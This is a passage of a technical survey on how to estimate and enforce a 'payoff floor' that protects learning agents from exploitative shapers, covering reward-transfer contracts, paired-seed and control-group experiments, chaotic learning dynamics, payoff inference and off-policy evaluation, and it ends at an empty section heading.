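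*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies formal contracts between learning agents. One agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, the rule could transfer 1.5 from a lone defector to the cooperator. Cooperation then becomes each player's best move whatever the other does. Both players get −1, which they prefer to the −2 they would get if either refused the rule.

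The veto keeps each agent from doing worse than it would without a contract, provided that it can predict both outcomes. But the proposer can charge for signing. If it asks the other player for a payment of 1, that player gets −2 whether it signs or refuses, while a signed contract gives the proposer 0. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the proposer takes the entire gain and leaves the others indifferent between accepting and refusing. They suggest limiting transfers to make the result fairer, though this may reduce the total payoff.

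Their training method also addresses the lack of foresight. The agents first play under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each contract is worth to them, and then learn which contracts to propose and accept. In most of the complex games tested, this produced at least as much total reward as training a single controller for all the agents. But the main results report totals, so they do not show whether each agent did better than it would have by refusing. The theory also assumes only one proposer. With several, an agent may propose a contract that would leave it better off if it later refused another agent's, which is another way to manipulate the baseline.

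Work on fair contracts addresses the problem of division. Tłuczek and colleagues add to the principal's objective a penalty for wealth inequality among all parties, including the principal. They test it in two simulated games with two agents of differing ability. In their version of Coin Game, the agents collect coins, and in Gather-Trade-Build, they collect resources, trade them and build houses. The table compares four arrangements, using the penalty weight that worked best in each game.

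| Arrangement | Coin Game, total | Coin Game, poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build, total | Gather-Trade-Build, poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no principal | 44.6 | 18.0 | 171.0 | 63.0 |
| Self-interested principal | 3.4 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Principal that always pays out 2/3 | 45.5 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 38.3 |
| Principal with a penalty for inequality | 45.5 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 75.5 |

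The self-interested principal did badly even for itself in Coin Game, where production collapsed. The worst-off party there earned less than 0, and it must have been an agent because the principal's payoff cannot be negative. That agent could have earned 0 by rejecting every contract, so the option to refuse did not fully protect it.

The penalty made the outcome far more equal, but in Coin Game both agents fell below a floor set at what they would get without the principal. The three parties shared 45.5 points and the poorest got 14.7, so none can have averaged more than about 16.1. Without the principal, even the poorer agent got 18.0. The agents did worse because they had to share almost the same total with a third party.

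Results were more encouraging in Gather-Trade-Build, where the total rose so much that the poorest party got more than the poorer agent had earned without a principal. However, the reported figures do not show whether the richer agent still earned as much as the 108 it had averaged alone. The result also varied widely between runs. With heavier penalties, the poorest party's payoff fell to about 33, well below 63.0.

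Other notions of fairness also allow agents to end up worse off. *Fair Contracts*, a 2025 paper by Castiglioni, Chen and Li, defines a set of contracts as fair if no agent would prefer another agent's task and pay, according to Tłuczek and colleagues. This rule compares the agents with one another, so it could hold even if the principal made all of them equally worse off.

A designer could combine the two ideas by guaranteeing the learner its uninfluenced payoff plus a share $\sigma$ of any joint gain. Let $L$ and $P$ be the payoffs of the learner and the shaper, and let $L_0$ and $P_0$ be their payoffs under the baseline. The rule is then

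$$L \;\geq\; L_0 + \sigma\,\bigl[(L + P) - (L_0 + P_0)\bigr].$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the baseline is mutual defection, so $L_0 = P_0 = 1$.

| Learner's share of the gain ($\sigma$) | Learner per round | Shaper per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (floor only) | 1.00 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| 1/4 | 1.80 | 3.40 | 5.20 |
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

These are the best outcomes for the shaper under each rule. Here a larger share for the learner also raises the total, because the shaper can profit only by defecting less. However, the rule requires a second counterfactual estimate, of what the shaper would have earned under the baseline. A shaper that can exaggerate $P_0$ can reduce the gain it has to share.

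## Estimating the uninfluenced payoff with copies and control groups

Every version of the floor requires an estimate of the uninfluenced payoff, which nobody can observe in a learner that has already met the shaper. If the learner is a program, an evaluator can copy it before the shaper arrives and measure what the copy earns under the baseline. If copying is impossible but many similar learners exist, the evaluator can leave a random group of them unshaped. If neither option is available, the evaluator has to infer the payoff from behaviour, which the next section covers.

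### Running the learner twice

The copying procedure has five steps.

1. Save everything that affects how the learner will learn. This includes its policy, its stored experience and the internal state of its optimiser, as well as the state of the environment.
2. Choose a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.
3. Run one copy with the shaper for all $N$ episodes, letting it learn as usual. Call its total payoff $Y_1$.
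4. Restore the saved state and run another copy with the baseline partner, using the same seed. Call its total payoff $Y_0$.
5. Record the difference $D = Y_1 - Y_0$, then repeat with new seeds and average the differences.

If the floor covers a population of learners, each pair should start from a different learner's saved state.

A single pair is weak evidence, so the evaluator needs enough pairs for luck to average out. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) study agents that must not fall far behind a known policy while they learn. They point out that even an optimal policy can earn less than the known one in a particular run because of bad luck.

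How many depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two totals. If their standard deviations across seeds are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) \;=\; \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}.$$

A positive correlation helps because luck that affects both runs cancels in the subtraction. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the variance is $2(1-\rho)/n$. A 95% margin of error of 0.1 then requires

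$$n \;=\; 2(1-\rho)\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \;\approx\; 768.3\,(1-\rho).$$

| Correlation between the two runs | Pairs needed | Learning runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1,153 | 2,306 |
| 0 | 769 | 1,538 |
| 0.5 | 385 | 770 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 154 |

Runs that share a seed can be highly correlated. Sharma (2025, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*) simulated an economy in which 100 households and a government all learn, and compared runs with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. In one comparison, basic income lowered a 0-to-1 index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the same runs were treated as independent.

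Shaping may produce lower correlations than this. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, and that basic income only adjusted the details. But a shaper often tries to move the learner into a different regime.

The correlation could even be negative. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the learners that started out most cooperative did worst against the shaper, but they would probably do best against a tit-for-tat baseline. If the seed determined how cooperative a learner was at the start, sharing it would make the estimate less precise than using separate seeds. $\rho$ is therefore worth measuring in a small pilot before deciding how many pairs to run.

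### When shared seeds stop helping

Two runs with the same seed can still have different luck. An ordinary random number generator produces a fixed sequence, so one extra draw in either run changes which number each later event receives. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. If person 1 catches the disease, the program draws another number for the incubation period, and person 2 gets the third number in the sequence. If a vaccine protects person 1, person 2 gets the second number instead and may fall ill only because the number changed. The same mismatch occurs if a shaper uses more random numbers than the baseline partner does.

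Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "learner's move, episode 3, round 12". This requires deciding which events count as the same in both runs. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees a different health worker in each run. The patient's random number could be tied to the appointment, and so stay the same, or to the pair of people, and so change. For a payoff floor, it should be tied to the round, because the partner always differs between the two runs.

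As a placebo test, the evaluator reruns the baseline with a partner that draws an extra random number and ignores it. If the learner's payoffs change, the random draws are misaligned between the two runs.

The evaluator may be unable to share some of the randomness between runs, for instance when the learner is a language model on someone else's servers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) divides the variation in an agent's reward into a part due to the environment, called the *luck share*, and a remainder that includes the agent's own random choices. If the luck share is 0.3 in both runs and the evaluator can match only the environment, $\rho$ cannot exceed 0.3, and the margin of 0.1 requires at least 538 pairs. Sakib also shows that matching can make payoff comparisons more precise but the training signal noisier. In one small example, it cut the variance of the comparison by 9% but more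 than doubled the variance of the gradient used for training. Pairs that work well for measuring a shortfall may therefore work less well for training the shaper to avoid one.

Even perfect matching helps less as the shaper's real effects build up. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, simulated an HIV prevention programme. Compared with reusing the seed, matching every draw cut the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 over five years, 2.3 over 20 years and 1.4 over 50 years. The benefit shrank because the programme eventually affected most of the simulated people. This is a problem for a payoff floor, which needs a long period $N$ to catch late exploitation.

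Neural networks can also diverge after a tiny change. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical image classifiers on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one network in each pair. Altering a single weight at the start led the two networks to different solutions. Changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Networks that started from a pre-trained model were usually far more stable, although further pre-training made some language models less stable.

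Learners with different weights can still get similar payoffs, just as the classifiers reached similar accuracy. But in a game like Stag Hunt, one solution can yield 4 points per round and another 1. This kind of divergence pushes $\rho$ towards zero, so the evaluator again needs about 769 pairs, although the average difference remains unbiased.

### Leaving some learners unshaped

Nobody can copy a person or a business, but a platform may deal with thousands of them. The evaluator can randomly assign learners to either the shaper or the baseline partner, then compare the two groups' average total payoffs over the same period. The comparison should include learners that drop out, since a shaper could otherwise improve its measured results by driving away those it had harmed.

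With groups of $n_1$ shaped and $n_0$ unshaped learners and unit standard deviations, the variance of the difference between their mean payoffs is $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$. Equal groups need 769 learners each for a margin of 0.1. A platform that leaves a tenth of its learners unshaped needs 427 controls and 3,843 shaped learners for the same margin.

When shaping helps, the smaller control group means fewer learners miss the benefit, which in ShapeLLM's Stag Hunt would be 2.66 points per round for each learner. But if shaping is harmful, shaping nine learners in ten exposes far more of them to that harm. A cautious evaluator would shape a few learners first and expand only if they did well, ending with a small control group.

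The control group has to stay in place because the uninfluenced payoff can change over time. Suppose controls earn 1 point per round in spring, but by autumn better conditions would let unshaped learners earn 1.5. A floor based on the spring figure would let the shaper take the extra 0.5. New learners may also differ from earlier ones, so the evaluator should keep assigning some of them to the control group and compare learners that started at about the same time.

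The right baseline is what learners would have earned if the shaper had never influenced them. Switching the shaper on and off for everyone would avoid a permanent control group, but it only measures what learners earn after the influence stops.

### When shaped and unshaped learners interact

Controls are also misleading if the shaped learners affect them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines this problem for companies that test two recommendation algorithms on separate groups of users but train both on everyone's data. It describes a field experiment in which one group received more newly published content. The other group began consuming more of it too, though its algorithm had not changed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

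The error can make the worse algorithm look better. Li and colleagues consider a greedy algorithm, which always picks whatever has worked best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An algorithm that explores well has much lower regret. When the two share data, the exploring algorithm incurs the regret of trying poor options, and the greedy algorithm uses the results. The greedy algorithm's regret then stays below a fixed amount, so it appears better.

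With shaping, the error could go in either direction. Suppose a shaper has taught many learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An unshaped learner that always defects earns 4 points in the fifth of its rounds it plays against them and 1 point in the rest, where both players defect. It averages 1.6 instead of 1, which would set the floor 0.6 too high. If the controls trained on the shaped learners' data and picked up the same exploitable habits, their payoff would fall and the floor would be too low.

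Li and colleagues propose a check for companies that introduce an algorithm in stages. If overall performance falls as more users move to the algorithm that looks better, the comparison probably has the wrong sign. For a payoff floor, the evaluator could track how the controls' payoff changes as the shaper reaches more learners. If controls average 0.95 when the shaper reaches 10% of learners and 0.75 when it reaches half, a straight line through these points gives a payoff of 1.00 with no shaping. This assumes the effect is proportional to the share of learners shaped. It also works best if the two stages run at the same time in separate places, since drift could otherwise explain the change.

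Another option is to assign whole groups that rarely interact, as the field experiment did with countries. But learners in the same country share much of their luck, so a thousand of them in ten countries may provide little more information than ten independent learners. Keeping the two groups' training data apart is also possible, but Brennan notes that this leaves less data for training. Controls that learn from a tenth of the usual data will probably learn more slowly than they would in a world without shaping, which would make the floor too low. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the data together and weights each point by how likely it is to have come from one group or the other.

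### How small errors grow

If the evaluator can copy the learner but not its environment, it could build a simulator of the environment from past data and run the copy in it. Garcelon and colleagues explain why this becomes unreliable over long periods. If the simulator's model of the environment is off by up to $\epsilon$, the estimated total after $t$ steps can be off by order $t\epsilon$. Taking the constant as 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 gives an error of up to 1 point after 100 steps and up to 100 points after 10,000.

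More data makes $\epsilon$ smaller, but not quickly enough to stop the total error from growing. Garcelon and colleagues note that $\epsilon$ cannot shrink as fast as $1/t$ when the data come from an agent that is trying to earn well as it learns. If $\epsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total error grows as $\sqrt{t}$, from 10 points after 100 steps to 100 after 10,000, while the error per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A tolerance set per step can therefore cover this error, but a fixed tolerance on the total eventually cannot.

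Garcelon and colleagues avoid replaying the agent by evaluating the policies it used and comparing them with a baseline policy that never changes. This comparison does not work for a payoff floor, because the learner's policy would have kept changing under the baseline too.

Errors grow much faster if the learning process is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If they double every ten rounds, an error of one in a million in the learner's starting policy becomes about 0.001 after 100 rounds and about 1 after 200. Measuring the starting policy ten times more precisely would delay the error's growth to any given size by only 33 rounds.

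Chaos arises in many theoretical models of learning in games. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, prove that exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights) is chaotic from almost every starting point in a substantial family of two-player games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that learning may be chaotic even when each player has only two actions. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) finds that adjusting the learning rate over time does not necessarily prevent chaos, but *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that learners who gradually forget old payoffs can avoid it. It is unclear how far these results carry over to neural networks. Kwok and colleagues found that the differences between their networks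 did not grow exponentially.

### Predicting the average when the path is unpredictable

A payoff floor needs the learner's average payoff, which may be predictable even if its path is not. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study a large population of drivers who repeatedly choose between two roads. Each road costs more to use as its traffic increases, and the drivers learn by multiplicative weights. If a share $x_t$ of them takes the first road on day $t$, the share the next day is

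$$x_{t+1} \;=\; \frac{x_t}{x_t + (1-x_t)\,e^{a(x_t-b)}} .$$

Here $b$ is the share at which both roads take the same time, and $a$ rises with the learning rate and the size of the population. If $a$ is below $2/(b(1-b))$, the share settles at $b$. Above that, the share can cycle or become chaotic, but its average over time is still $b$.

Calculating the drivers' average cost from this average share would be a mistake. Suppose the roads are identical, so $b = 1/2$, and each road's cost equals the share of drivers on it. At $a \approx 11$, the share on the first road alternates between 90% and 10%. Each day 90% of drivers are on the crowded road, so the average cost per driver is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The average share is 50%, which would give a cost of only 0.5, and an evaluator who used that figure would set the floor too high.

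Averaging the cost itself over a long run gives the right answer, and Bielawski and colleagues show that this can work even when the daily share is chaotic. Long-run averages of payoffs, costs and regret converge because the share keeps returning to the same values with the same frequencies. However, two long-run patterns sometimes coexist, and the average cost can then depend on the drivers' starting share. At $a = 26$ and $b = 0.3868$, some starting shares lead to a cycle that repeats every four days and others to one that repeats every six.

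The average is therefore predictable if nearly all relevant starting points lead to the same long-run pattern and the period $N$ is long enough for that pattern to dominate. If they lead to several patterns, the evaluator should run copies from a representative sample of starting states so that each pattern gets its proper weight. These results concern a very simple game, and nobody appears to have shown the same for learners built from large neural networks.

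### Setting the floor with a margin for error

If the evaluator sets the floor at its best estimate of the uninfluenced payoff, the floor will be too low about half the time. Using an upper confidence bound instead makes this less likely. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to an agent that must achieve at least a set fraction of the total performance of a baseline policy whose value is unknown. The agent tries a new policy only if a low estimate of its own total performance is at least that fraction of a high estimate of the baseline's.

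For a payoff floor with separate control and shaped groups, the evaluator can set

$$F \;=\; \bar Y_0 + z\,\frac{s_0}{\sqrt{n_0}} + \delta - \varepsilon$$

and require

$$\bar Y_1 - z\,\frac{s_1}{\sqrt{n_1}} \;\geq\; F .$$

The bars denote group averages, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the measured standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With $z = 1.96$, both confidence bounds hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time. The allowance $\delta$ covers errors that a larger sample would not remove, such as those caused by interference between learners or a faulty simulator.

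Suppose controls average 1.00 point per round and shaped learners 1.20, with standard deviations of 1 and no tolerance or allowance. With 100 learners in each group, the floor is 1.196 and the low estimate for shaped learners is 1.004, so the shaper fails. With 400 in each group, the floor is 1.098 and the low estimate is 1.102, so the shaper narrowly passes. An allowance of 0.05 for interference would make it fail again.

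Pairs of copies make the test easier to pass because the evaluator can put a single bound on the average difference:

$$\bar D - z\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}} \;\geq\; \delta - \varepsilon ,$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $z = 1.645$ gives 95% confidence. At a correlation of 0.9, $s_D$ is about 0.45, and 100 pairs with the same average payoffs give a lower bound of 0.13, comfortably above zero. If the evaluator plans to check 20 times, it can divide the 5% chance of error among the checks, which raises $z$ to about 2.81. The lower bound is then 0.07, and the shaper still passes.

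This rule also gives the shaper a reason to support good measurement, because each missing control raises the upper bound and therefore the floor. If the floor were set at the best estimate instead, the shaper would lose nothing on average when the evaluator used few controls.

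## Inferring the uninfluenced payoff from observed behaviour

An evaluator that can neither copy the learner nor leave similar learners unshaped must rely mainly on the record of what the learner did under the shaper's influence. If that record contains only moves, the evaluator has to infer the learner's payoffs, its learning rule and its policy before the shaper arrived, and use all three to predict what the learner would have earned under the baseline.

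Most research on this kind of inference is about what a shaper must know to steer an unfamiliar learner. The results apply here too because the evaluator works from the same evidence, but a payoff floor requires more information than steering does.

### Why low regret reveals so little

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a shaper cannot always secure its Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm. The proof uses two games in which the shaper's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. The table shows both games with one small constant set to 0.1.

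| Shaper's move, learner's move | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff in game 1 | Learner's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, Right is always better for the learner, so the shaper's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1 per round. In game 2, the shaper can earn about 0.5 per round by playing Top slightly more than half the time, because the learner's best reply is then Left.

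Suppose the learner starts by playing Right in every round. A shaper that does well in game 1 must settle on Bottom, and Right is the best reply to Bottom in both games. The shaper therefore sees the same moves in either game and earns 0.1 even in game 2. Playing Top often enough would reveal which game it is in, because the learner switches to a standard no-regret algorithm once the shaper has deviated far enough from Bottom. But Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar set that threshold just above how far the shaper's own algorithm can deviate in game 1 and still do well. Every shaper algorithm fails in this way against some no-regret learner.

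An evaluator watching the same play could not set a floor based on the best static terms, because under those terms the learner would earn 1 per round in game 1 and about 0.5 in game 2.

The payoffs of mean-based learners are especially hard to infer, because while such a learner keeps playing an action it already favoured, its moves reveal nothing about how it values the shaper's new behaviour. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe games in which a shaper needs exponentially many rounds to learn its best commitment against mean-based learners, but far fewer against no-swap-regret learners. According to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), payoffs are easier to infer when learners forget quickly, because the shaper can try a new behaviour and treat the learner's response as an approximate best reply to it.

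### Recovering payoffs from a known type of learner

The shaper can make this inference once it knows more about the learning rule. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar first consider *ascent* learners, which always adjust their policy in a direction that would have earned more against the shaper's last move. If the learner has two actions, the direction of each adjustment shows which action was the better reply.

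The Stag Hunt in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) serves as an example. Two hunters get 5 each and two gatherers get 2 each. If only one player hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. The shaper doesn't know the learner's payoffs, so it hunts with probability $p$ and watches whether the learner's probability of hunting rises or falls.

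1. At $p = 1$ the learner hunts more, and at $p = 0$ it hunts less. Somewhere in between is a tipping point at which it is indifferent.
2. At $p = 0.5$ hunting would earn the learner 2.5 and gathering 3, so it hunts less. The tipping point is above 0.5.
3. At $p = 0.75$ hunting would earn 3.75 and gathering 3.5, so it hunts more. The tipping point is below 0.75.
4. At $p = 0.625$ it hunts less, which leaves the range from 0.625 to 0.75. Further halving closes in on 2/3.

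Each test takes two rounds, one to play $p$ and one to see the response, so the shaper can locate the tipping point to within 0.01 in 18 rounds. It then knows that the learner's loss from hunting when the shaper gathers is twice its gain from hunting when the shaper hunts. The shaper keeps $p$ slightly above 2/3 to steer the learner towards hunting, since a learner exactly at the tipping point might hunt or gather. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar extend the search to shapers with more than two actions, but leave open whether it works when the learner has more than two.

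Their other method applies to *mirror ascent*, a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights, if the shaper knows the rule's settings. Let $y_t(b)$ be the probability that the learner plays $b$ in round $t$, and let $\eta$ be its step size. With exponential weights and two actions, a round in which the shaper plays $a$ changes these probabilities according to

$$\ln\frac{y_{t+1}(b_1)}{y_{t+1}(b_2)} - \ln\frac{y_t(b_1)}{y_t(b_2)} \;=\; \eta\,\bigl[u(a,b_1) - u(a,b_2)\bigr].$$

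Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the probability of $b_1$ rises from 50% to 52.5%. The left side is then about 0.1, so $b_1$ pays the learner 1 point more than $b_2$ against that move. The shaper can repeat this for each of its own moves to fill in a table of payoff differences. If the updates are noisy, it has to average over many rounds, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A learner can add noise on purpose to hide its payoffs, but this would also hide them from an evaluator trying to protect it.

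Both methods assume that the shaper sees the learner's probabilities of choosing each move. Someone who saw only the learner's moves would first have to estimate those probabilities while they kept changing.

### Payoff levels that steering does not require

Even a perfect application of these methods leaves out something a floor depends on. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar treat two payoff tables $u$ and $u'$ as equivalent if

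$$u'(a,b) \;=\; c\,u(a,b) + \mu(a), \qquad c > 0.$$

The number $c$ rescales the learner's payoffs, and $\mu(a)$ shifts all its payoffs against a given shaper move by the same amount. Neither changes the learner's best reply, so a shaper that only wants to steer the learner can ignore both.

In the Stag Hunt, subtracting 4 from both of the learner's payoffs when the shaper hunts gives an equivalent table.

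| Learner's move | Original, shaper hunts | Original, shaper gathers | Altered, shaper hunts | Altered, shaper gathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The tipping point is 2/3 in both versions, so a learner that responds only to payoff differences behaves the same way in each. Suppose the baseline partner always gathers, so the uninfluenced payoff is 2. A shaper that always hunts gets the learner to hunt too. The learner then earns 3 points per round more than the uninfluenced payoff in the original game, but 1 point less in the altered game.

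The scale of the payoffs matters less, because with a tolerance of zero, multiplying all of one learner's payoffs by ten doesn't change whether that learner is above the floor. Scale does matter when the tolerance is a fixed number of points or when the evaluator averages over several learners.

Someone who can pay the learner can recover the scale of its payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that adds a payment to each action and adjusts the payments to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible. On average, the payments come to cancel the differences in payoff between actions. If hunting is worth 1 more than gathering, for example, the principal ends up paying 1 more for gathering. The method works on any no-regret learner and measures its preferences in units of payment. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information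 Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends it to games with several stages, where the principal sees only the outcome that occurred.

Neither method recovers $\mu(a)$, because paying the learner for its own actions cannot reveal how much it values the shaper's. One remedy would be to let the learner choose its partner. It should prefer a partner that hunts in the original Stag Hunt, where this lets it earn 5 instead of 2, and one that gathers in the altered version. The choice turns a payoff level into a payoff difference between the learner's options, though the learner would need time to learn which partner was better. A simpler solution is to record the learner's payoffs when they are visible, as they would be for a business that keeps accounts.

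### Two learners that fit the same data

We can know every payoff and still not know what would have happened under the baseline. Suppose a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma alternates between cooperating and defecting, whatever the learner does. Learner A treats its partner's moves as unrelated to its own and learns to defect. Learner B uses the same rule but also checks whether its partner copies its moves, and learns to cooperate if it does. This shaper doesn't copy, so B behaves exactly as A does.

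| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per round with the shaper | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payoff per round with a tit-for-tat baseline partner | 1 | 3 |
| Result | 1.5 above the floor | 0.5 below the floor |

More data from the same shaper would not help, because the two learners differ only in how they respond to something this shaper never does. A few rounds against an opponent that copies the learner's last move might be enough to tell the learners apart.

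Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general version of this result for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers want to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. From the existing data, observers can infer only that the difference between the treatments' expected benefits, according to the AI's model, is between −0.4 and 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the AI could choose either treatment.

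Data from additional environments narrow the range. But if observers know that conditions will change but not how, they can't rule anything out from past behaviour. An evaluator therefore has to specify the baseline fully before inferring anything about it. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows the effects of its actions in the original environment, and a learner still in training may be harder to predict.

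The problem is easier if the evaluator can list the possible learning rules in advance. Huang and colleagues study agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards they face. A mediator knows the game's payoffs and has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one. It cannot reset the agents, so it has to identify their rule and steer them in a single run. It first trains on simulations of every candidate to learn a strategy that adapts to the agents' behaviour.

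An evaluator could use such a list to set a floor by discarding the rules that don't fit the data and simulating the rest under the baseline. If only A and B were left, the uninfluenced payoff would be either 1 or 3. But if the true rule isn't on the list, the simulated payoffs may not include the correct one.

### Reweighting the shaper's own data

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would do using data collected under another. Suppose the evaluator has records of $n$ learners that all met the same shaper, including their total payoffs $G_i$. It can give more weight to the runs in which the shaper happened to behave as the baseline partner would have:

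$$\hat V(b) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{b(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})} .$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the history of run $i$ before round $t$, and the fraction compares how likely the baseline partner $b$ and the shaper $\pi$ were to make the move that followed. A learner responds to a given history the same way whichever partner produced it, so the learner's probabilities cancel. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the learning rule, which makes this method attractive for a payoff floor.

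This inference requires *overlap*, which means that the shaper must have some chance of making every move that the baseline partner might make in the same situation. In practice, the shaper's chance of matching the baseline over the whole learning period must also be fairly large. If the shaper chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, it matches a tit-for-tat partner for 10 rounds in 1 run out of 1,024, and for 20 rounds in about 1 run out of a million. For 100 rounds, the chance is about 1 in $10^{30}$. A shaper that follows a fixed plan might never match the baseline.

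*DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, describes two responses when overlap fails. One is to evaluate a different policy that stays closer to the data, but for a payoff floor this would mean moving the baseline towards the shaper's own behaviour, which defeats the purpose. The other is to accept a range of possible values. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits a policy's value into the parts that the data do and don't cover, then bounds the uncovered part by assuming that similar situations have similar payoffs.

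Suppose 80% of what would happen under the baseline resembles the data and has an average payoff of 2 per round, and any payoff must be between 0 and 4. With no further assumptions, the uninfluenced payoff is between 1.6 and 2.4. If we assume the other 20% is similar enough to the data that its payoffs are between 1.5 and 2.5, the range shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. A cautious evaluator would use the top of the range. Over a long learning period, though, the share that doesn't resemble the data could approach 100%, and the range would then depend almost entirely on the similarity assumption.

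### Reconstructing a path from a hidden starting state

Carroll and colleagues give an early worked example of estimating a counterfactual path. Their 2022 study compares recommenders and also asks how a particular user's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had been in place from the start. Nobody observes those preferences directly, and the existing recommender may already have changed them. Their procedure has two steps.

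1. One neural network looks at a user's later choices and infers the user's preferences before the first recommendation. The result is a probability distribution over possible preferences.
2. Another network starts from this estimate and rolls it forward under the other recommender. It draws a set of recommendations, predicts what the user would choose, adds the choice to the simulated history and repeats. Averaging many such simulations gives the counterfactual path.

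The true counterfactual never appears in the training data, so Carroll and colleagues train the second network to reproduce the path each user actually followed, given the estimated starting preferences. They hope the network learns how preferences change in general and can apply this to a recommender the user never encountered.

Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. In one test, a related network that only predicts forwards simulated a population under random recommendations and produced preference shifts similar to the true ones. A harder test was to predict the counterfactual preferences of individual users. Carroll and colleagues checked these predictions by running the same simulated users with the random recommender. The predictions were somewhat worse than in the other tests, which they attribute to errors in the estimated starting preferences and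 to the change of recommender.

They also used the same three sets of preferences to estimate the scores of two recommenders whose true scores appeared earlier. "Natural" preferences are again those formed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Score | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run RL | True | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
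| Long-run RL | Estimated | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Long-run RL trained on all three scores | True | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-run RL trained on all three scores | Estimated | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the two recommenders correctly by total score. That is enough to choose between them, but checking whether a recommender meets a floor requires accurate scores. Measured by natural preferences, the ordinary RL recommender has a true score of −1.09 but an estimated score of 2.05. If the floor were the myopic recommender's score of 2.01, the RL recommender would narrowly pass on its estimated score, even though its true score is far below the floor.

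The conditions were also favourable. The method assumes a known *choice model*, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to choose each item. A moderately wrong formula did little harm, and larger errors led to worse predictions of users' choices, which an evaluator could observe. But different preferences can produce the same choices, and no amount of choice data can then distinguish them. The training data came from recommenders that often behaved randomly, so it overlapped heavily with the random baseline, which data from a single determined shaper would not do.

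The main experiments did not use the full two-step procedure either. The random recommender always offers the same mix of items, so a network could predict natural preferences without simulating each choice. This shortcut would not work with a tit-for-tat partner, because that partner responds to the learner. No later study appears to have tested the full procedure on real users, or on a learner whose partner was trying to shape it.

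### Who should make the estimate

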